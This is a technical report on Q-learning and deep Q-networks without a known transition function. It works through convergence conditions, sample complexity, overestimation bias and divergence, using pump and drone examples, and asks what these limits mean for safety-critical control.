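# Deep Q-learning without a known transition function: limits for safety-critical systems

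## Background: action values, transition functions and learning without a model

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each available action in each situation, and it normally picks the action with the highest estimate. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, and *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gave a detailed proof that the estimates converge to the correct values under certain conditions. Deep Q-learning, introduced in 2013, represents the estimates with a neural network instead of a table.

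Q-learning does not use the probabilities that govern what happens next. This is convenient when nobody can write those probabilities down, as with traffic at a junction or an aircraft in gusty wind. However, the program then has to learn from experience, its own or somebody else's, that an action can end badly. A bad outcome in a video game means a lost life and a restart, but in a hospital or a chemical plant it may be much more serious.

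### States, actions and values

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r for each action taken in each state, and a transition function T(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. Whether this holds depends on what the state includes. If a machine is more likely to break after a month of heavy use, the description is Markov only if the state includes the wear.

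A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can also use the whole history, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that such policies cannot outperform the best policy based only on the current state.

To compare policies, we need a single number for a whole stream of future rewards. The usual choice is the discounted sum, which multiplies a reward k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value, and one fifty steps away counts for about half a percent. The quantity 1/(1−γ), here 10, is called the effective horizon and roughly measures how many steps ahead still matter.

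The action-value function Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q* is the version for the best policy. Anyone who has Q* can act optimally without further calculation, by taking the action with the largest value in whatever state comes up. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\big]$$

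The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Q* appears on both sides of the equation, but exactly one function satisfies it when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Value iteration finds this function by starting with any table of values, putting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new table, and repeating. Each sweep shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times what it was.

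### A pump with two speeds

Suppose a pump is either running or broken. While it runs, an operator chooses at each step between two speeds, fast and slow. A fast step gives a reward of 2, even if the pump breaks on that step, which happens with probability 0.01. A slow step gives a reward of 1 and never breaks the pump. A broken pump stays broken and gives a reward of 0 at every step. The discount factor is 0.9.

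When T is known, one line of algebra gives each value. Always running slow is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Always running fast has a value V that satisfies V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V, so V = 2/0.109 = 18.35. Running slow for one step and fast from then on is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18.35 = 17.51, which is slightly less than 18.35, so always running fast is the optimal policy. Q* for the running pump is therefore 18.35 for fast and 17.51 for slow.

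Value iteration reaches the same numbers through repeated sweeps. From a table of zeros, the first sweep gives 2 for fast and 1 for slow, the second gives 3.78 and 2.80, and the fiftieth gives 18.29 and 17.46. Every sweep uses the transition probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 as weights in the Bellman equation, and the sum cannot be computed without them. The weights also determine which action is optimal. If running fast broke the pump more than one time in nine, slow would be the optimal choice.

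### Replacing the sum with one observed step

Watkins and Dayan set out the difference plainly. Dynamic programming, the family of methods to which value iteration belongs, assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are known, and a Q-learner starts without them. What the Q-learner has is a stream of observed transitions: in state s it took action a, received reward r and found itself in state s'. After each one it changes a single entry of its table:

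$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

The term r + γ max Q(s',a') is the target. It matches the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, except that it uses the next state that occurred instead of an average over all possible next states. The bracketed expression is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference added to the estimate.

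On the pump, with α = 0.5 and a table of zeros, the first few updates go like this.

1. The pump runs fast, pays 2 and keeps running. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2, so the estimate for fast moves from 0 to 1.
2. The pump runs slow, pays 1 and keeps running. The best estimate for a running pump is now 1, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the estimate for slow moves from 0 to 0.95.
3. The pump runs fast again and survives. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the estimate for fast moves from 1 to 1.95.

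The second and third targets contain an estimate that the first update had just produced. Updating a value estimate towards a target that contains other value estimates is called bootstrapping. It spreads information about a distant reward backwards through the table one step at a time, and it spreads errors in the same way.

A single observed step can replace the full sum because the targets are right on average. If the table already holds the correct values, a fast step that the pump survives gives a target of 2 + 0.9 × 18.35 = 18.51, slightly too high, and a fast step that breaks it gives a target of 2, far too low. With ninety-nine survivals for every failure, the targets average 18.35, the correct value. The failure probability affects this average through how often failures occur, so nobody has to specify it.

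Individual targets can still be far off. With α = 0.1, one breakage lowers the estimate for fast from 18.35 to 16.71, below the 17.51 for slow. A learner that then starts on a new pump and always picks the action with the higher estimate will run the pump slow for about a dozen steps before switching to fast. Shrinking α over time reduces these swings. The convergence proof assumes that α shrinks in this way and that every action is tried in every state infinitely often.

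Two features of the update matter throughout this report. The first is that the learner never estimates T, which is what "model-free" means. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists lower memory use among the advantages of model-free methods. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has a billion entries, while a table of action values has 100,000. The disadvantage is that action values are harder to reuse than a model. If the price of water changed, a model of the pump would still be usable, but every entry in a table of action values would reflect the old price.

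The other feature is the maximum over a' in the target. It uses the table's highest value for any action in the next state, whichever action the system actually took there. The data can therefore come from a behaviour policy quite different from the one being learned, such as that of a cautious human operator or an older controller. This is called off-policy learning, and it is why people hope to train controllers from existing logs.

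### Deep Q-networks

A table works for a pump with two states. It does not work for a camera image, because almost every image is new and a table has nothing to offer about a state it has not met. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a neural network and trained it on seven Atari 2600 console games from the screen image and the score. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, did better than all previous approaches on six of the games and surpassed a human expert on three. (By 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a successor had succeeded in 57 games.)

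The network takes in the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because one frame does not show which way the ball is moving. It has one output for each joystick action, so a single pass gives the estimated values of all the actions at once. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose an action. With probability ε pick one at random, and otherwise pick the one with the highest estimated value. This is ε-greedy exploration. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there.
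2. Carry out the action, and put the transition (state, action, reward, next state) into a replay store. Theirs held the most recent million frames.
3. Draw a small batch of transitions at random from the store, 32 in their case.
4. For each one, compute the target r + γ max Q(s',a'), or just r if the game ended there.
5. Adjust the network's weights a little to reduce the squared difference between the target and its current output.

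Deep Q-learning uses a replay store because successive frames are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to whatever is on the screen. Sampling at random from a large store mixes old and new situations and allows the same transition to be used in many updates.

The target network addresses a different problem. Updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but the values in a network share weights, so moving a value towards its target also shifts the target. The remedy is to compute targets from a second copy of the network, which stays frozen while the first one trains and is refreshed at intervals. The group added this copy to its 2013 algorithm in the version of DQN it published in *Nature* in 2015, the version people usually mean by the name.

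Scores differ greatly between Atari games, so during training Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. They acknowledged that this removed the distinction between large and small rewards. In the pump example, this clipping would reverse which policy is better. With a reward of 1 at both speeds, always-fast has a value of 1/0.109 = 9.17, while always-slow still has a value of 10. Here the change happens to favour the gentler policy, but clipping would also give a catastrophic failure the same −1 as a minor fault.

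Exploration also works differently outside a game. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler, linear form of Q-learning to train a switch that decides when a six-rotor drone should cut its thrust and open a parachute. They found ordinary ε-greedy exploration unusable because opening the parachute is irreversible and an episode runs to hundreds or thousands of steps. Even with ε as low as 0.01 and two actions, a random deployment happens about once in 200 steps. Fewer than one episode in a hundred gets through 1,000 steps without one, so the training data would contain very few completed flights.

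### Four levels of access

"The transition function is unknown" can describe very different situations. In the drone study, nobody had a usable formula for the transition function T, but a simulator could return a next state for any state and action. A hospital that has only old patient records also lacks T, and it has no way to sample new transitions.

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) classifies access to the transition function by whether the learner gets the full probabilities or only a sample, and whether it can query any state or must continue from the state its last action led to. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) treats a fixed record as a separate form of access, and adding it gives four levels.

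| Access | What the learner can obtain | On the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Full transition function | Every transition probability | The 0.01 is there to read |
| Simulator | A sampled next state for any state and action, as often as wanted | A million fast steps, at no cost in pumps |
| Live trajectories | A sampled next state, but only from the state the system is in now | Each observed failure costs a pump |
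| Fixed record | Transitions that some earlier policy produced | If the operators always ran it slow, nothing about fast |

Value iteration uses the first kind of access, full transition probabilities. Q-learning needs only the third, live interaction, and can also run on the fourth. Moerland and colleagues note that the first three form a natural order, since anyone with the probabilities can draw samples from them, and anyone with a simulator can choose to move only forwards. Each kind in this order is easier to obtain than the one before it. Live interaction is available wherever there is a real system, and full probabilities are usually the hardest to obtain.

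The third level includes two kinds of access, and the difference matters a great deal for machines that break. *AI Planning* (2024), a survey of planning methods, separates episodic access, where the world resets after an episode ends, from continuing access, where the learner "only lives once". Most experiments assume resets. A plant with a single pump has no resets, so its Q-learner would observe one failure, after about 100 fast steps on average, and receive no further data.

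The word "model-free" therefore describes the algorithm, and a project that uses such an algorithm may still rely on a model. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, observe that although Q-learning is model-free, the policy often trains in a simulator that relies on models. Moerland and colleagues define a model as anything that one can query at states and actions in any order, and by that definition the drone simulator is itself a model. If engineers build a pump simulator with a failure probability of 0.001 where the real one is 0.01, Q-learning will converge to a value of 19.82 for running fast, which is correct for the simulator but wrong for the real pump. Q-learning assumes nothing about T, so this error comes from the failure probability built into the simulator.

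A replay store also makes the distinction between learning with and without a model less clear. Watkins and Dayan remarked in 1992 that a learner which replays its remembered transitions endlessly ends up with the optimal actions for that sample, just as if it had estimated T from the sample and planned with the estimate. If the store holds 50 fast steps, there is a 60% chance that none of them includes a failure. Endless replay of such a store gives the fast action a value of 20, which is correct for a pump that cannot break.

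The points above concern whether learning reaches the optimal policy, which is a separate question from whether that policy is safe. In the pump example, a Q-learner that succeeds completely will run the pump fast at every step, so the pump will eventually break with probability 1. A learner that settled on slow, through bad luck or a faulty update, would have failed at the task as the rewards define it, but its pump would run forever. Engineers can make slow the optimal choice here by attaching a large enough penalty to failure, but someone has to choose the size of that penalty.

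## What Q-learning guarantees when each value has its own table entry

When every state-action pair has its own table entry, Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof applies, and the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, give a nearly self-contained version of the argument. The conditions are:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has a separate entry.
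2. The learner observes the full state, so that the next state depends only on what it sees and what it does.
3. The transition function and the rewards stay the same throughout learning.
4. Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.
5. The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
6. For each pair, the learning rates α at its successive visits add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

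Condition 6 implies condition 5 because no α exceeds 1, so the rates can sum to infinity only if the number of visits is infinite. Setting α = 1/n at the nth visit to a pair satisfies condition 6, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and the squares sum to about 1.64. A constant α fails because the sum of its squares is infinite. A rate that shrinks too fast fails because its own sum is finite. With α = 1/(n+1)², for example, the starting guess keeps half the weight in the final estimate.

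### Why the table converges

The proof has a deterministic part and a random part. The deterministic part starts with two tables that differ by at most d in any entry. Their maxima in any given state also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ. After one exact Bellman backup, the tables therefore differ by at most γd, so the backup is a contraction. Since a backup leaves Q* unchanged, each sweep of value iteration brings the table closer to Q*. On the pump, the first sweep reduces the largest error from 18.35 to 16.51, exactly nine tenths of its initial value.

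Q-learning uses only sampled backups, which are correct on average, and each update adds a fraction α of the sampling error to the table. The learning rates sum to infinity, so the contraction can remove any starting error. The sum of their squares is finite, which keeps the total variance of the added noise finite, and the noise's effect dies away. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, state this as a general lemma that covers Q-learning and several related algorithms.

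Regehr and Ayoub follow Watkins and Dayan's original, less standard proof, which builds an artificial decision process from the learner's history. When action a is taken in state s, this process looks up the last time the learner took that action there and, with probability equal to the α of that visit, replays what happened. Otherwise it moves to the visit before, and so on, until the record runs out and the process ends with no further reward. At any moment, the Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this replay process. Under the theorem's conditions, the replay process's transition probabilities approach the real ones as the record grows, and the table approaches Q*.

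### Which conditions real systems break

A plant violates condition 3 because its equipment wears. Suppose the operators of a line of identical pumps have logged 10,000 fast steps with 100 failures, and wear then raises the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.2. The slow speed is now better, since 0.2 is more than one in nine. But α = 1/n gives old and new targets equal weight, and in such an average the recorded failure rate passes one in nine only after about 11,400 more fast steps and 2,300 more broken pumps.

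The usual remedy is a constant α, which keeps the learner responsive, but the estimates no longer converge. Chen and Maguluri (2026) show in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* that the initial error then shrinks geometrically, but an error remains whose mean square is at most proportional to α. If a pump has only the fast speed and is replaced after each breakage, the estimate under α = 0.1 keeps fluctuating around 18.35 with a standard deviation of 1.12. With α = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.35. The true values of fast and slow are only 0.84 apart, so their estimates can easily be in the wrong order at the larger rate. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a 4-by-4 gridworld with γ = 0.99. Over 20,000 episodes, larger constant rates left more bias, while rates that fell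 to zero by the end of the run did about as well early on and also converged.

Driving mainly violates condition 2. Sensor readings can miss parts of the true state, such as a pedestrian behind a parked van or the intentions of other drivers. Medical treatment violates it too, since a patient's chart records only a few of the many relevant variables. Treatment can also violate condition 3, because the same dose can act differently as an illness progresses, and two patients with identical charts may not share a transition function.

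Condition 5 is the hardest to meet in safety-critical systems because it requires infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, including dangerous ones such as full throttle towards a barrier or ten times the normal dose. Singh and colleagues assume, as is common in this literature, that every state can be reached from every other. That assumption fails if the car can be wrecked or the patient can die, because the system cannot return from those states to earlier ones.

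Q-learning also evaluates a different policy from the one the learner follows. Its target uses the best next action, while a learner that satisfies condition 5 keeps taking other actions too. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example with γ = 0.9. Without exploration, moving right from the middle state has a value of 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the learner takes a heavily penalised action in a neighbouring state so often that moving left becomes better, at 58.8 against 58.6. Q-learning converges to the values without exploration, however much the system explores. SARSA, a related algorithm, uses the action the system actually takes next in its target, so it learns to avoid states where exploring is dangerous.

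### How many samples a good table takes

A guarantee of convergence in the limit allows almost any speed. Suppose a pump has only the slow speed, so that its value is 10 and nothing about it is random. The estimate starts at 0, and each update multiplies its error by 1 − α(1 − γ). Two schedules for α can both satisfy the theorem and still differ greatly in speed. With α = 1/n, the error after n steps is roughly proportional to n^(−0.1), and the estimate takes about five billion steps to come within 1 of the true value. With α = 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), it takes 90 steps.

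Bootstrapped targets start out wrong and improve only as the table does, but the 1/n rate gives early targets as much weight as later ones. Halving the error takes 2^(1/(1−γ)) times as many steps, which is 1,024 times at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ times at γ = 0.99. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 that Q-learning with the 1/n rate has this kind of exponential growth. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) shows that the rescaled schedule, the one that took 90 steps, reduces the number of steps needed to a polynomial in 1/(1−γ).

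Uneven sampling slows the 1/n rate further. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari bounds the error by a multiple of 1/t^(R(1−γ)) when that exponent is below one half, where t counts all updates and R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. If the rarest pair is sampled a tenth as often as the most common and γ is 0.9, the exponent is 0.01, and halving the bound takes about 10³⁰ times as many updates.

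A well-chosen rate does far better. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, consider a learner with a simulator that supplies a fresh sample for every pair in each round, and rewards between 0 and 1. They ask how many samples bring every entry within ε of Q*. The answer, up to constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The best earlier bounds had a fifth power. The fourth cannot be improved for plain Q-learning, because Li and colleagues also construct a process with four states and two actions on which it needs at least on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) rounds, with either a constant or a rescaled rate.

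Methods that estimate the model need only the third power. They count how often each next state followed each state-action pair, treat the resulting frequencies as the transition function, and plan with them. No method can do better than the third power in the worst case. The table gives the number of samples per pair for a maximum error of 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| γ | Effective horizon | Q-learning, α = 1/n | Q-learning, well-tuned α | Estimating the model |
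|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10⁷ | 10⁴ | 10³ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10³⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10³¹³ | 10¹² | 10⁹ |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second has an effective horizon of 10 seconds at γ = 0.99 and 100 seconds at γ = 0.999. These are ordinary settings for a machine, and at them the last two columns differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This is the worst-case gap, because the lower bound comes from one process designed to be hard, and many tasks will be easier.

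Plain Q-learning has this gap, but not every model-free method does. Variance-reduced Q-learning keeps a reference table, estimates that table's backup from a large batch, and then learns only the difference. This version reaches the third power once ε is small enough. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether model-free methods can match the best possible rate in all regimes while keeping their memory advantage. Model-based methods already match it, even when data are very scarce.

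The learning rate is also hard to tune. Li and colleagues' analysis uses a constant rate of order (1−γ)³ε², or about one millionth for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, far below the 0.1 typical of textbook exercises. For rates of the form c/(n+h), Chen and Maguluri find that convergence can be arbitrarily slow when c is below a threshold. For Q-learning, that threshold depends on how often the rarest state-action pair occurs, which nobody knows in advance. Rates that shrink more slowly than 1/n have no such threshold, but their guaranteed convergence is slower.

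### One trajectory and its rarest pair

A learner on a real machine gets only a single trajectory, and how often it visits each state-action pair depends on the behaviour policy. With |S||A| pairs, the long-run frequency of the rarest one, μ_min, is at most 1/(|S||A|) and usually much smaller.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proved that the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, where the best earlier analysis had its square. The newest bound comes from Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*. For ε up to 1, and again up to logarithmic factors, the following number of steps is enough:

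$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2} + h$$

Here h is the longest expected time to get from one pair to another when the trajectory is run in reverse. The first term is the number of steps needed to average out the noise, and the second is the one-time number needed to get around the whole system. Peng also shows how to choose the learning rate without knowing μ_min. The algorithm spends half the run counting visits, sets a constant rate from the smallest count, and learns on the other half. The result requires a fixed behaviour policy under which every pair remains reachable from every other.

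The factor 1/μ_min matters most for safety, because more careful operation makes dangerous pairs rarer and so increases the bound. Suppose a plant enters an overpressure state once in 100,000 steps, and the operators then open the relief valve 99 times out of 100. The pair "overpressure, valve left shut" occurs once in ten million steps, or about once every four months at one step a second. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the first term of the bound is 10¹¹ steps, or about 3,200 years.

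That figure overstates the need in some cases, because it is what an accurate value for every pair requires, while a good decision in the overpressure state only requires ranking the two actions correctly. If leaving the valve shut wrecks the plant nine times in ten, a handful of observations will establish the ranking. If it does so once in a thousand times, a handful will almost certainly contain no accident, and leaving the valve shut will look better in the data if it saves any money. A better learning rate does not help with a pair that has not yet come up, because its entry still holds its starting value. Peng uses this fact to derive a lower bound that holds for any learning rates.

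### Why the maximum inflates values

Li, Cai and colleagues show that the sample bound needs only the third power of 1/(1−γ), rather than the fourth, when there is only one action and so the maximum is taken over a single value. Adding a second action raises the bound by another factor of 1/(1−γ), which Chen and colleagues attribute to overestimation.

If a state has two actions, both worth exactly 0, and the learner's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, each estimate is right on average. But the larger estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. A target that uses this maximum is too high by γ × 0.5 on average, and updates pass the error to earlier states. If the estimates in every backup have fresh noise of the same size, the overestimate b settles where b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and 49.5 at γ = 0.99. More actions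 increase the overestimate. With ten, the largest estimate averages 0.998, which nearly doubles b at γ = 0.9.

This does not contradict the theorem, because under its conditions the noise in the estimates vanishes, and so does the overestimation. But the overestimation can shrink slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound for a simple task in which one state has k actions with random rewards of standard deviation σ and the learner uses the 1/n learning rate. After n episodes, the expected overestimate is still at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

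Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates of the true values, and the bound for overestimates shrinks more slowly. The maximum in the update target tends to select overestimated actions, which spreads their errors to other estimates, and to exclude underestimated ones. Lee cautions that the difference is between two upper bounds, so individual runs need not show it.

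Rare failures readily trigger this mechanism. Suppose a pump has twenty speed settings, each with a 0.1 probability of breaking it on any try, and a learner has tried each setting ten times. On average, about seven settings will have no recorded failures, and the chance that at least one does is 99.98%. The maximum is then taken from one of these settings, so the learner values every state that leads to the pump as if it had a setting that never fails.

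Thrun and Schwartz described this overestimation in 1993, and van Hasselt proposed the best-known remedy, double Q-learning, in 2010. The learner keeps two tables and updates one, chosen at random, at each step. It uses the table it is updating to select the best next action and reads that action's value from the other. In the example with two worthless actions, the second table's error is independent of the selection, so the average estimate is 0, which is the true value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that the method converges under the same standard conditions as Q-learning.

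Double Q-learning can underestimate values instead. Suppose the two actions are worth 1 and 0, with the same noise of ±1 in each estimate. The single maximum averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. The double estimate selects the worse action a quarter of the time and averages 0.75, which is 0.25 too low. Underestimates are often less dangerous than overestimates, but not if the undervalued action is braking. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes a 2021 variant intended to reduce this underestimation and to remove wrong solutions at which double Q-learning can settle.

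Double Q-learning does not always remove the upward bias either. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which one action leads to a state with small expected losses and highly variable rewards. With two actions and 10% random exploration, a learner using the true values would take the bad action 5% of the time. Plain Q-learning showed substantial overestimation. Double Q-learning came much closer to 5% but stayed slightly above it even after settling.

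The same correction exists for deep Q-networks (DQN). In 2016 van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found substantial overestimation in DQN on Atari games. Their Double DQN selects the next action with the current network and takes its value from the frozen target network. The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* describes the result as a partial fix. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that the method still depends on the quality of the targets. No version of this correction adds information about actions the system has hardly tried.

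### From errors in the table to losses in the policy

An operator cares about the policy and not about the table as such. Suppose every entry is within ε of Q*, and the system always takes the action with the highest estimate. At worst, the estimate for the best action is too low by ε and the estimate for the chosen one is too high by ε, so a single choice gives up at most 2ε of value. The same can happen at every later step, and the discounted sum of these losses is

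$$V^*(s) - V^{\text{greedy}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where V is the expected discounted reward from state s under each policy.

In the pump example, the loss can equal this bound exactly. The values of fast and slow differ by 0.835. If the estimate for fast is 0.4175 too low and the estimate for slow is 0.4175 too high, the two are tied, and the system may choose slow forever. It then earns 10 instead of 18.35, a loss of 8.35, which equals 2 × 0.4175/0.1. With an error of 1 in each entry, the bound allows a loss of 20, which is more than the 18.35 the pump can earn, so the guarantee is useless.

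The bound also raises the sample requirement. Under this argument, keeping the policy's loss below L requires ε = L(1−γ)/2. Substituting that into the rate for plain Q-learning raises the power of the effective horizon from four to six. For γ = 0.99, L = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this requires on the order of 10¹² samples per pair. A sharper analysis may give a lower requirement for a particular problem, but ε here is the largest error anywhere in the table, including the entry for the rarest pair.

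Measuring ε directly requires knowing Q*, so in practice engineers watch a learning curve, a plot of reward or estimated value against training time, and stop training when it levels off. The curve can level off while ε is still large. For the pump with only a slow speed and α = 1/n, the estimate is 7.65 after one million steps and 7.81 after two million, which looks level on a plot even though the true value is 10.

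A reward curve can be even more misleading. Suppose a learner controls the ordinary two-speed pump, starts with a table of zeros, never explores, and happens to run the pump slow on its first step. Its estimate for slow rises above 0 while its estimate for fast stays at 0, so it runs the pump slow from then on. Its reward is 1 at every step, so the curve is flat, and its estimate for slow settles at 10. But its estimate for fast remains wrong by 18.35.

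If the transition function were known, a single exact backup would reveal the mistake, because it would change the entry for fast from 0 to 2 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 10 = 10.91. If no entry changes by more than d in such a backup, the contraction property guarantees that every entry is within d/(1−γ) of Q*. A learner that has only the transitions it has observed cannot run this check on an action it has never taken.

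## What changes when a neural network replaces the table

The guarantees so far depend on each state-action pair having its own table entry. A neural network uses the same weights to compute every value, so a controller that has learned to brake for one cyclist can also brake for the next. But an update to those weights can also change the target it was computed from, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

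### How one weight can grow without limit

The smallest example has two states and a single weight w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second. Each state has only one action, which always leads to the second state. Every reward is 0, and γ is 0.99. Both true values are therefore 0, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

Suppose w starts at 1 and the learner updates only the first state, with a step size of 0.1. The target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the estimate is w, so adding a tenth of the difference raises the weight to 1.098w. The target and its distance from the estimate also grow by 9.8%, so each further update multiplies the weight by 1.098 again, and it passes 10,000 at the 99th update. In a table, the same updates would move the first entry from 1 towards 1.98 and no further, because the second entry would stay at 2.

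This failure requires the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the "deadly triad" in their textbook. Removing any one of the three from the example prevents the failure.

- Without function approximation, each state has its own entry, and the target stays still.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the sum of the rewards that actually followed, which is 0. Each update then multiplies w by 0.9.
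- Without off-policy learning, the data come from running the system. It leaves the first state once and then stays in the second, where each update multiplies w by 0.996. After 24 such updates the weight is back below its starting value, and it keeps shrinking.

The expected change in w is negative only if more than 96% of the data comes from the second state. A log with equal numbers of transitions from both states makes w grow, even though it covers everything the system can do.

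Leemon Baird published the best-known example of such divergence in 1995. In the textbook version, seven states share eight weights, all rewards are 0, and setting every weight to 0 gives the exact values. The behaviour policy visits the seven states equally often, while the policy being learned always moves to the seventh. The weights grow without limit, even when exact expected updates replace the sampled ones. DQN combines the same three elements by design: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning.

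### Why the contraction argument fails

The convergence proof for tables relies on an exact Bellman backup shrinking the largest error by a factor of γ, which it still does here. With w = 1, the two estimates are 1 and 2, and an exact backup changes both to 1.98, so the largest error falls from 2 to 1.98. But no value of w gives 1.98 in both states. If both states count equally, the least-squares fit is w = 1.188, which makes the estimates 1.188 and 2.376. The largest error is now greater than it was before the backup, and each further round multiplies it by 1.188 again.

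Alternating the backup and the fitting step need not bring two value functions closer together, because each step's guarantee applies to a different measure of distance. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a smoothed version of the Bellman backup shrinks the largest difference between two value functions. The fitting step is guaranteed not to increase the average squared difference, weighted by how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. But the fitting step can increase the largest difference, as it did above from 1.98 to 2.376, and the backup can increase the average squared difference. The calculation above used the exact transition probabilities, so sampling noise did not cause the increase.

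### The projected Bellman equation

Most exact results concern linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. A neural network with fixed hidden layers is linear in this sense. Training the hidden layers changes the features during learning, which makes the analysis harder.

A linear learner usually cannot satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. The most it can aim for is a set of weights that reproduces itself when the learner carries out one exact backup and then refits. This condition is the projected Bellman equation:

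$$\Phi\theta = \Pi_D\,\big(R + \gamma P V_\theta\big)$$

Here θ is the list of weights, and Φ has one row of features for each state-action pair, so Φθ is the list of estimated values. R is the list of expected rewards, P contains the transition probabilities, and V_θ is the largest estimate in each state. Π_D is the least-squares fit, weighting each pair by its share D of the data. Lee and Lim (2026), in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that the equation's solutions are exactly the weights at which the average Q-learning update is zero. The equation depends on the data distribution, so a different log of the same plant can have a different solution.

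The pump illustrates how badly this can go. Suppose an engineer uses a single weight and takes the immediate reward as the feature, so the estimate is 2w for fast and w for slow. The operators have always run the pump slow. Every target is then 1 + 0.9 × max(2w, w), and a solution has to satisfy

$$w = 1 + 0.9\,\max(2w,\, w)$$

If w is positive, the maximum is 2w and the equation gives w = −1.25. If w is negative, the maximum is w and the equation gives w = 10. Each answer contradicts its assumption, so the equation has no solution. Q-learning on this log, starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, reaches estimates of about 2,700 for slow and 5,500 for fast after 100 updates, although no pump with these rewards can be worth more than 20.

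If each slow step has a reward of −1 instead, and the features stay the same, the two solutions are w = −10, which is the correct value of always running slow, and w = 1.25. A learner that starts below 1.25 ends at −10, and one that starts above it diverges.

Even with fast steps added to the original log, the weight grows without limit unless more than about 65% of the steps are fast. If all the steps are fast, the weight settles at 9.17. The estimate for fast is then 18.35, which is correct, but the estimate for slow is 9.17 instead of 17.51.

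Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, prove that these outcomes are possible whenever a learner has one weight and its behaviour policy ignores the current estimates. In their numerical example, the state is a single real number that halves at each step before random noise is added, and a coin flip chooses between two actions. The projected equation has one solution, two or none, depending on three parameters.

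### Two solutions even with perfect features

Poor features do not fully explain this failure. The features in the pump example cannot represent 18.35 and 17.51 together, but Mehta and Meyn construct problems in which the features can represent the true Q-function exactly and the projected equation still has a second, wrong solution.

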